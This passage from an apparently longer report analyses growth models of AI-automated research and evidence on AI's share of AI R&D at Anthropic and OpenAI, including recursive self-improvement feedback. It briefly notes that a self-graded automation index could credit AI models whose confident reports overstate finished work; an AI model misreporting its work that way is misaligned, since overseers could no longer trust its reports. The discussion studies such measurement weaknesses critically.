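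Finally, Coey argues that AI may change λ and β by directing research better and by making earlier work easier to find and combine. Coey acknowledges that the evidence so far is anecdotal. AI could also lower λ if researchers who use the same tools pursue the same ideas. These possibilities are a good reason to try several values in a forecast, but they don't show that the true values are more favourable.

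### Models without lasting acceleration

Some economists model AI as a tool for human researchers and find that it doesn't accelerate growth for long. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, build three such models. They leave out AI that could do any work a person can, which they consider science fiction, so people remain essential by assumption.

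In one model, AI steers researchers away from dead ends, which raises λ. The growth of knowledge then keeps rising if the number of researchers grows and collapses if that number shrinks. Another model has two stocks of knowledge, AI algorithms and general knowledge (everything else), and progress in each makes research on the other more productive. If λ is 0.8, β is 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for algorithms, and the population grows by 1% a year, general knowledge grows by 1.6% a year and algorithms by 5.2%. In the third model, AI helps researchers use older knowledge.

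Almeida and his co-authors simulate the last two models with population projections for the United States. AI knowledge grows rapidly at first, for about ten years in one simulation, and then more slowly. In the long run, its growth follows the population. They conclude that a growth explosion would require an unlikely combination of parameters.

That conclusion is less secure than it appears. Growth settles down in the model with two stocks only if

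β for general knowledge × β for algorithms > λ²

With the chosen values, the left side is 1.24 and the right side is 0.64. The β of 0.4 for algorithms comes from research on semiconductors, but the chip density figures described earlier imply a β of about 0.2. The left side would then be 0.62, slightly below the right side, and growth would accelerate even though people still took part in all research.

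Almeida and colleagues also report that general knowledge would shrink by 1.6% a year if the population fell by 1% a year, but their equation for research cannot produce negative growth. Growth would instead fall towards zero, which still supports their argument that population matters when researchers are irreplaceable.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how firms choose research projects when they innovate by combining existing ideas. In the model, combining ideas from distant fields is harder but leads to bigger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it. Above some level of automation, firms respond by choosing smaller and safer projects.

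With the main parameters, projects become less ambitious once AI does about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge still grows faster with more automation because innovations come more often. With other parameters, ambition peaks at 25% automation, and knowledge grows more slowly once automation passes about 70%.

This slowdown comes from firms' incentives, so governments could reduce it, for instance with longer patents. It also depends on the assumption that AI's price rises in line with knowledge and wages, so that AI never becomes cheaper relative to researchers.

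Evidence on how AI affects the choice of projects is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. They also cite research showing that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, led scientists to work more on proteins whose structure had been unknown. A forecaster could reasonably reduce AI's effect on growth to allow for less ambitious research, but nothing in the model justifies setting the effect to zero.

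### Experiments, trials, computing power and energy

Research would still need laboratories, patients, chips and electricity even if AI could do all the thinking. When inputs are complements, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the scarcest one. If that input is laboratory capacity and it grows by 10% a year, TFP grows by 3.2% a year with a β of 3.1. This is ten times as fast as when researchers are the scarcest input and their number grows by 1% a year. A physical limit can therefore allow much faster growth than a shortage of researchers, as long as the economy can keep producing more of the scarce input.

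**Laboratory experiments.** A chemist who wants to know whether a new battery will last has to charge and discharge it many times, however quickly AI proposed the design. But researchers may need fewer tests. Bazzichi and colleagues describe work on AI that ranks molecules, materials and designs before expensive testing begins. If better ranking raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to two in ten, the same laboratory would make twice as many discoveries. Robots could also increase the number of tests a laboratory can run.

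Early signs suggest that the gains from automating research will be smaller than they sound. Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which bioscience researchers found that AI and automation gave them more routine work, such as checking data and supervising laboratory robots. Forecasters have reason to assume a smaller effect on growth in fields that rely more on physical experiments, but not to leave out automated research in fields such as software and mathematics, where much of the work needs no laboratory.

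If a clinical trial has to follow patients for five years, AI can't make it shorter. Suppose a company needs five years to find a drug and seven to test it. If AI found the drug instantly, the total would fall from twelve years to seven. AI could improve the success rate of trials, and companies can run many trials at once if they have enough patients and doctors.

Long clinical trials delay the benefits of automated drug research, but they don't reduce the number of drugs that eventually reach patients. So it is reasonable to leave automated drug research out of a forecast that covers a few years, but hard to defend leaving it out of one that runs to 2050 or 2075. Clinical trials also don't affect research in most other industries.

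**Computing power.** AI developers use much of their computing power for experiments, training and testing trial versions of new systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with computing power for full training runs, the supply of data and any research tasks that still need people. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a million more automated researchers would achieve little without more chips to test their ideas.

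A shortage of chips would slow the feedback within AI research and could prevent an explosion that relied on software alone. Better algorithms let developers run more experiments on the same chips, but this helps only if small experiments predict how large systems will behave. Companies can also buy more chips, and the supply of computing power has been growing far faster than the number of human researchers. It is therefore reasonable to forecast a smaller effect on growth that rises as computing capacity expands.

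**Energy** could limit growth because chips, laboratories and robots all need power. Bayesian Investor expects it to replace human labour as the main limit after 2030. A permanently fixed energy supply would be a more serious obstacle than the land and other fixed resources in Trammell and Korinek's example, which assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is below 1, an essential resource in fixed supply eventually sets a ceiling on output.

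However, companies can build more power stations, and research can reduce the energy each calculation or experiment needs. Construction takes years, so limited power could slow the early stages of automated research considerably. A forecaster can allow for this by tying growth in computing power to growth in electricity supply, which would make AI's contribution to research smaller and later but still above zero.

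## Does Epoch AI's GATE model include automated research?

GATE includes research on computer chips and AI software, but it leaves out AI's effect on all other research. Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025. Commentators often contrast it with institutional forecasts because its default settings produce world growth above 20% a year. GATE holds total factor productivity (TFP) constant, so this growth comes from machines taking over work and from investment in more machines, not from AI finding a better battery or a new medicine.

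### How investment becomes digital workers

GATE simulates the world economy year by year from 2025. The launch article, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts of the model, which cover computing, automation and production. Together they form a loop:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on R&D for hardware and software.
2. This spending raises effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
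3. Some of the effective compute goes into training more capable AI, which can do more kinds of task.
4. The rest runs "digital workers", AI systems that do those tasks.
5. Output rises, so the economy can spend more on chips and R&D.

A single imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions, aiming to give households the most valuable consumption over time.

At the start, AI and other computing can already do 10% of tasks. That share stays the same until the largest training run passes a threshold of effective compute. It then rises steadily, by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in effective compute under the default settings, until AI can do every task. Full automation takes about 10^36.5 operations of training, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start. Epoch AI took the higher number from an estimate based partly on the human brain and evolution,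 and lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41.

GATE calculates the number of digital workers on a task by dividing the computing power assigned to it by the computing power needed to match one person. For the hardest tasks, it assumes that matching one person takes 10^24 operations a year. The computing power available at the start could run only 10,000 such workers, even if AI were capable of the tasks. If effective compute rose a millionfold, it could run 10 billion, almost three times the world's present workforce of 3.6 billion.

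Output then follows from

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

where T combines all the labour tasks that people and digital workers do, K is capital other than computers, and F stands for resources in fixed supply, such as land. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so fixed resources don't limit growth unless the user changes that setting. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61.

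### Which research GATE models

Hardware and software each have their own version of the idea production equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (R&D spending)^λ

Hardware efficiency means computing power per dollar, and software efficiency means the useful work done by each computation. The exponent φ corresponds to β, so a higher φ means improvements get harder to find more quickly. Trammell and Korinek use the same letter for 1 − β, so a reader can't compare their values of φ directly with GATE's.

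The default λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling R&D spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. The default φ is about 0.08 for hardware and 0.32 for software, so doubling efficiency slows later progress by about 5% in hardware and 20% in software. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

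These equations don't specify who does the research. Epoch AI measures research effort by spending, partly because human labour will matter less as AI automates research. Automated AI R&D is therefore only implicit in the model. Digital workers raise output, which can pay for more R&D, but a dollar of R&D doesn't buy more research when AI gets cheaper. A user who expects AI to make research spending more productive has to change λ or θ by hand.

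The equations also leave out the direct feedback described earlier, in which better AI software enlarges the research workforce that improves it. In GATE, that feedback has to pass through the whole economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain that software efficiency could rise by several factors of ten within a year only if the economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. They conclude that GATE doesn't allow a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it.

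Epoch AI's own inputs suggest that this choice matters. Research on computer vision, chess programs and other software gives a λ/φ of about 1.25 when the input is human labour. A ratio above 1 means that direct feedback would accelerate software progress on a fixed stock of computing power. GATE reduces λ from 0.4 to 0.14 because extra money raises research labour less than proportionally, which lowers the ratio to 0.44. That reduction might not apply if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to effective compute. The ceiling on software efficiency would still eventually end the acceleration.

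### Why TFP stays constant

GATE has no equation for research outside computing, and total factor productivity (TFP), the A in its production function, never changes. Epoch AI states that this release does not allow AI to automate research that affects output mainly through TFP. Human researchers can't raise TFP in the model either. GATE's assumption about TFP is more pessimistic than the World Bank's baseline, in which world TFP grows by 0.8% a year.

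Epoch AI's modellers left out growth in total factor productivity (TFP) because their method cannot easily handle consumption that grows without bound. Many parameter values would produce such growth if AI could raise TFP. To produce an 80-year simulation, the program searches for the best spending plan over about 160 years. If the equations gave infinite output after 40 years, the program would have no meaningful numbers for the remaining 120. Epoch AI adds that a model with such growth would probably also need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

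The difficulty arises because GATE also assumes that AI can eventually do every task. Once it can, automated research makes growth accelerate no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI could have included research by limiting how much work AI can take over, but then the model would no longer cover full automation, its main subject.

Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out idea production outside computing may make GATE's results too conservative, and lists adding it as future work. The omission would probably have the largest effect after full automation. Growth usually levels off at that point in models that rely only on accumulating machines and computing power, and Epoch AI wants to test whether this still happens once AI can also produce ideas.

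Epoch AI does not appear to have released a later version with this extension. Its *epoch impact report 2025* describes GATE as a framework released that year, and the online documentation mentions no newer version.

Other modellers have found a way to include the missing term, but an equation alone doesn't make the effect large. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents DICE-AI, a model of the economy and the climate in which

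growth rate of A = baseline growth + θ × (additional AI output) × A^(−β)

The paper says the second term can represent the automation of R&D. The modellers set θ cautiously, so in one scenario AI raises TFP by only 0.265% over a decade, less than half of Acemoglu's estimate, which leaves research out. The equation allows for AI producing ideas, but how much this adds to growth over the decade depends largely on θ, which the modellers choose.

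### How partial automation produces 20% growth

In its launch article, Epoch AI reports that during automation the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

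A simplified calculation from GATE's production function shows why partial automation has such a large effect. Suppose digital workers are so plentiful that the tasks they can do no longer limit output, and the people they replace all move to the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share f of tasks, T rises to (1/(1 − f))^2.54 times its level without automation. The table shows output as a multiple of its level without automation.

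| Share of tasks automated | Output with the same capital | Output once capital catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 21 |

Automating 30% of tasks instead of 10% raises output by about 50% with the same capital and by about 90% once capital catches up. This increase amounts to growth of 15% to 24% a year if the change takes three years, but only 2% to 3% a year if it takes twenty. The finding that growth exceeds 20% at 30% of tasks therefore depends on how quickly AI reaches that share, which in GATE depends largely on how much the planner invests.

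### The results Epoch AI rejects

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho think this is extremely unlikely to be correct. The IMF's October 2026 forecast for the same year is 3.4%.

The investment behind this growth is equally implausible. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner's best choice was to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching that point even a few years sooner would justify an enormous investment.

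GATE has three optional settings that reduce these results:

- **R&D benefits that companies can't capture.** The planner invests as though R&D were much less effective than it really is, because a company's research also benefits its competitors. Potlogea and Ho reduce its apparent effectiveness to a tenth.
- **Uncertainty about AI.** The planner isn't sure that full automation is possible. In Potlogea and Ho's run, there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
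- **No movement between jobs.** People whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other work, so the remaining tasks limit output more.

With all three settings switched on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation. This is evidence that GATE's acceleration doesn't depend on any one of these three simplifications, but the settings don't test GATE's assumption that AI will eventually be able to do all work.

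GATE's R&D setting barely changes the AI investment it predicts for 2025, perhaps because the setting doesn't apply to buying chips. Adding uncertainty reduces predicted investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the remaining gap between predicted and actual investment, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but they cannot say which matters most.

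They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know of obstacles the model omits. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and it weakens the growth results. If the planner invests too much, the model projects automation too early and annual growth too high, even if its production function is right.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the outputs show what would follow from a set of assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It considers them more useful for studying general patterns than for exact numbers. The program can also fail to find the best plan, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a surprising result persists.

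### What outside economists object to

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing the paper. He praised the model's treatment of AI technology, especially its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only newly bought chips.

Golub's only real disagreement is with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. An AI system starts when someone needs it and stops when the work is done, so in his view an economy accumulates algorithms and specialised machines instead. This is mostly a disagreement about terms, because GATE already calculates the number of digital workers from the available computing power.

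Golub's suggestions for later work matter more for the results. He considers it a significant limitation that σ stays fixed as AI changes. AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise or replace that person, so the same technology could first make human work more valuable and then less. Golub thinks allowing for this could change GATE's predictions considerably, and Epoch AI lists the fixed σ among the model's limitations. He also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and the behaviour of competing companies would change investment. GATE's R&D setting covers only part of this.

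Soon after GATE's release, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed it on their podcast in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell reasoned that perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new equipment such as robots, and that AI would have to take over all of that quarter almost immediately to reach 23% growth.

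Fradkin also pointed out that in GATE everything becomes automated and world output soars, yet nobody uses AI to invent new technology. AI doesn't make existing capital more efficient either, for example by deciding when to heat or cool a warehouse. Benzell added that AI may be most useful for improving tasks that machines already do. These omissions may lead GATE to underestimate AI's effect on growth.

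Most of their other objections suggest that GATE overestimates it:

- The model has no slow scenario. Even with the most pessimistic training requirement that the website accepted, Benzell got 10% growth in 2030.
- GATE applies one σ to every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Benzell recommends a low value, because the few tasks that are hard to replace will hold the economy back.
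- Full automation includes mining, cleaning and other physical work, but GATE has no separate process for building robots. Fradkin compared this to electric cars, which have still not replaced the existing fleet.
- A single planner decides how much the world saves. In reality, automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share, and governments could run large deficits. Benzell would let users set the saving rate themselves.

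The relationship between computing power and automation is another weak point. When Fradkin narrowed the range of computing power over which automation happens, the jump in growth moved by only a year, from 2027 to 2028. But economists have very little evidence for what that range should be, and it affects every later result.

Benzell and Fradkin concluded that GATE is useful for helping economists and AI researchers understand each other's assumptions, but not for prediction. Epoch AI itself gives similar advice.

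Epoch AI had already listed robots, market structure and the simplified task model among GATE's limitations. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho replied to critics more generally that some AI researchers think the model is too conservative, while sceptics think it is too aggressive. This is a weak defence, since errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. They also argued that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be forcing the model to produce the answer they expected. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify omitting a bottleneck supported by independent evidence, such as the time needed to build robots.

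Potlogea and Ho's conclusion is more moderate than their default simulation. They think GATE makes it hard to defend a probability below 1%, or one above 99%, that growth above 30% a year is possible this century.

### Why GATE and the institutions reach such different numbers

Potlogea and Ho contrast explosive growth with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. Three assumptions account for most of the difference between GATE and such estimates, and none is about research outside computing.

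In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects tasks that make up only 4.6% of GDP, while in GATE it becomes able to do most tasks within two decades and eventually all of them. If AI automated only 4.6% of labour tasks, output in GATE's production function would rise by 8% to 13%, even with unlimited digital workers. Spread over ten years, that is about one percentage point of growth a year. An economist could therefore accept GATE's production function and still forecast modest growth.

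Acemoglu assumes that AI makes the affected tasks 14.4% cheaper on average, so the gain he estimates is much smaller than 8%. In GATE, the amount of work done in an automated task can rise a thousandfold if there is enough computing power. Potlogea and Ho consider this growing AI workforce the main cause of explosive growth across standard models.

Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the computing capacity companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. This makes GATE's assumption about the number of agents more plausible, but it doesn't show that each agent could replace a worker, which GATE also assumes for every automated task.

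In the institutions' models, a productivity gain leads firms to invest more, but that investment doesn't make AI more capable. In GATE, the planner can invest to make AI more capable. The gains from automation therefore fund further automation, and the planner invests long before AI has produced much value.

| | Acemoglu | GATE, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 4.6% of GDP in ten years | Most tasks within two decades, eventually all |
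| Effect on an affected task | Costs fall by 14.4% | Digital workers can multiply |
| Investment | Responds to higher productivity | Also makes AI more capable |
| AI R&D | Not modelled | Funded from output |
| Effect of AI research on other technology | None | None |

The difference between a GATE simulation and an institutional forecast therefore mostly reflects how much existing work AI takes over and how fast, and is not an estimate of what automated research would add. AI R&D helps by making computing power cheaper, but with TFP held constant, neither the simulation nor the forecast includes new ideas in medicine, energy or manufacturing.

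## How far has AI automated research so far?

AI now does most of the coding at the companies that build it, but there is only weak evidence that this has made their research much faster. Most figures for AI R&D come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are measuring their own work. Outside AI R&D, the evidence consists mostly of individual results, and nobody has measured how AI affects research productivity across the economy.

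### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

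More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

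Self-rating weakens the result because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. For example, both might accept a confident report that work is finished. The line between AL3 and AL4 also depends on how closely a person directed the task, and some of that direction is not recorded in writing. With about 64% of the work at AL3, a slightly more generous grader could move many tasks into the "leads" group. The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% figure, as long as the grader applied the same standard to both months.

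Independent ratings of the same tasks would help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' access to its systems and data.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This is narrower than automated research in the growth models, where AI replaces people at every research task.

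By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's usage data. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

An hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, so 3.1 agent workdays do not amount to a research staff four times as large. OpenAI also found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Very little of the text agents produced was high-level planning.

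The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures have.

### Why a large share of the work may add little speed

Measures of AI's contribution differ widely, even within Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Yet in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress.

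These figures can all be right, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest taking as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, expresses this as

overall speed-up = 1 / (sum over all parts of: share of original time / speed-up of that part)

Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index were shares of working time. If Claude reduced the 26% of work it leads to nothing and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A more generous assumption is that Claude makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast. The remaining 10% takes as long as before. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast:

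1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) = 1.8

Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Staff work is also only one input to AI R&D. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If staff work has a weight of one-third in research effort and computing power has the rest, making staff 1.8 times as productive raises research effort by only about 22% (1.8^(1/3)). The gain is smaller if progress requires more experiments and the company cannot get more chips to run them.

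An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026, new security restrictions cut the computing power used for experiments with the company's most advanced models by 59%. Within a week, work on other models had taken up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI has sped up research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey (METR 2026). METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

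Controlled experiments are more reliable than surveys. In 2025 Becker and colleagues at METR studied experienced open-source programmers and found that AI made them less productive, but the AI systems they tested are now old. A similar experiment with current systems inside an AI company would help forecasters much more than another survey.

### Two research questions, two rejections

Evidence from outside the companies suggests that AI agents can now do the engineering in a research project but still struggle with the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how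 to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The papers' authors graded the results.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering.

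The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors', then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

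Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would reach at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

The experiment had only five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures, so the failures were probably not specific to Claude. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

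Some AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. An AI system from the company Sakana wrote three papers for a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

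AI performs much better when a computer can score each attempt. For instance, agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. If AI companies make most of their progress by improving measurable quantities, such as training speed, agents could accelerate AI R&D considerably even if they cannot write a good NeurIPS paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development works this way.

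Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. In a comparison Anthropic published, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers about how to proceed with AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing a good next step is easier than running a whole project, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed mainly because they did not question earlier choices.

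### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Probably not yet, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The nine researchers who wrote the September 2026 paper asked whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. This is a version of the condition for accelerating growth, applied to AI R&D alone. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

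strength of feedback = return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

1. The return to research is λ/β for AI software. Efficiency has tripled each year by one estimate, and the researchers assume that research effort also tripled, which gives a return of 1.
2. A rise of one unit in the natural logarithm of efficiency, which means multiplying efficiency by about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the index. A doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points.
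3. Each index point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how much productivity actually rose per point, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. This is a rise of about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the feedback at about 0.56, so each round of improvement is a little over half as large as the one before. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

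The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the researchers acknowledge, but a lower figure would strengthen their conclusion. Their estimate of the return to research is less secure because it uses a threefold annual rise in efficiency, which covers only the first stage of training. Another estimate in the same paper, which includes later stages, is tenfold. The table shows how the result changes when each assumption is varied alone.

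| Annual rise in software efficiency | Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Needed per index point | Estimated per index point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Fourfold | 15% | 9% | No |
| Threefold | Twofold | 15% | 4% | No |
| Tenfold | Fourfold | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Tenfold | Twofold | 7% | 4% | No |

Only the high efficiency estimate combined with the self-reported productivity gain passes the threshold. Both figures are among the least reliable, so the conclusion that feedback is still too weak seems reasonable. That conclusion could soon be out of date, because the 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

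Some research inputs are also growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year while efficiency grows at the same pace as before, the return to research is below 1 and the feedback is weaker.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If that continues, a company that automated its software research but could not expand its computing power would gain less than the calculation implies.

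Other researchers think acceleration is somewhat more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* agrees that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but suggests that newer systems are probably approaching it. It cites estimates that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, instead of at 1. If the return stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Several of its authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they know the work firsthand but also have an interest in how people see it.

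Even self-sustaining progress in AI R&D might not raise economic growth much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere in the economy. AI could become steadily better at improving its own training while remaining poor at research that lacks quick, clear feedback.

### Mathematics, biology and industry

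**Mathematics** suits AI because a computer can check a proof and provide feedback. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in its code, but mathematicians still have to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper and judge whether the result is new and important. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much AI has added to mathematical knowledge. But the release suggests that AI can now produce research in this field much faster than people can evaluate it, so expert review could become the bottleneck, as code review has at Anthropic. Few mathematical results raise TFP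 quickly, because someone has to find a use for them first.

In **biology**, it is hard to judge how much one discovery depended on AI. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The discovery's importance for a growth forecast depends on how much sooner it came because of AI. AI contributed much more if nobody would otherwise have found the enzyme system for another decade than if the Copenhagen group would have found it a few months later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers can't measure the speedup from a single discovery. They would need to compare many similar projects, some with AI and some without.

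Few such comparisons exist for science. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to Kirgis and colleagues' in the natural sciences, with experts comparing AI-written papers with published originals. This is a useful test of quality, but an AI system might have already seen the originals, which were public. Bazzichi and colleagues cite the finding that scientists who use AI publish more papers, but productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and more papers need not mean more useful ideas.

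Evidence from **industrial research** is the most relevant to growth forecasts, because companies turn the results into products. A good replacement for Toner-Rodgers's doubtful study of new materials would give AI to randomly chosen research teams and follow their results through to products. Finding candidate materials faster adds nothing to TFP if those materials later fail.

The available business surveys ask about AI in general. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers give no sign of a large effect so far, but an executive might not notice a small improvement in research, especially if it had not yet produced anything the firm could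 sell.

### What nobody has measured

The main thing missing from the data on AI R&D is how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Without those shares, economists cannot calculate how fast total research effort is growing, so they cannot reliably estimate the return to research. There is also little data on how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024, which makes recent gains in software efficiency hard to estimate.

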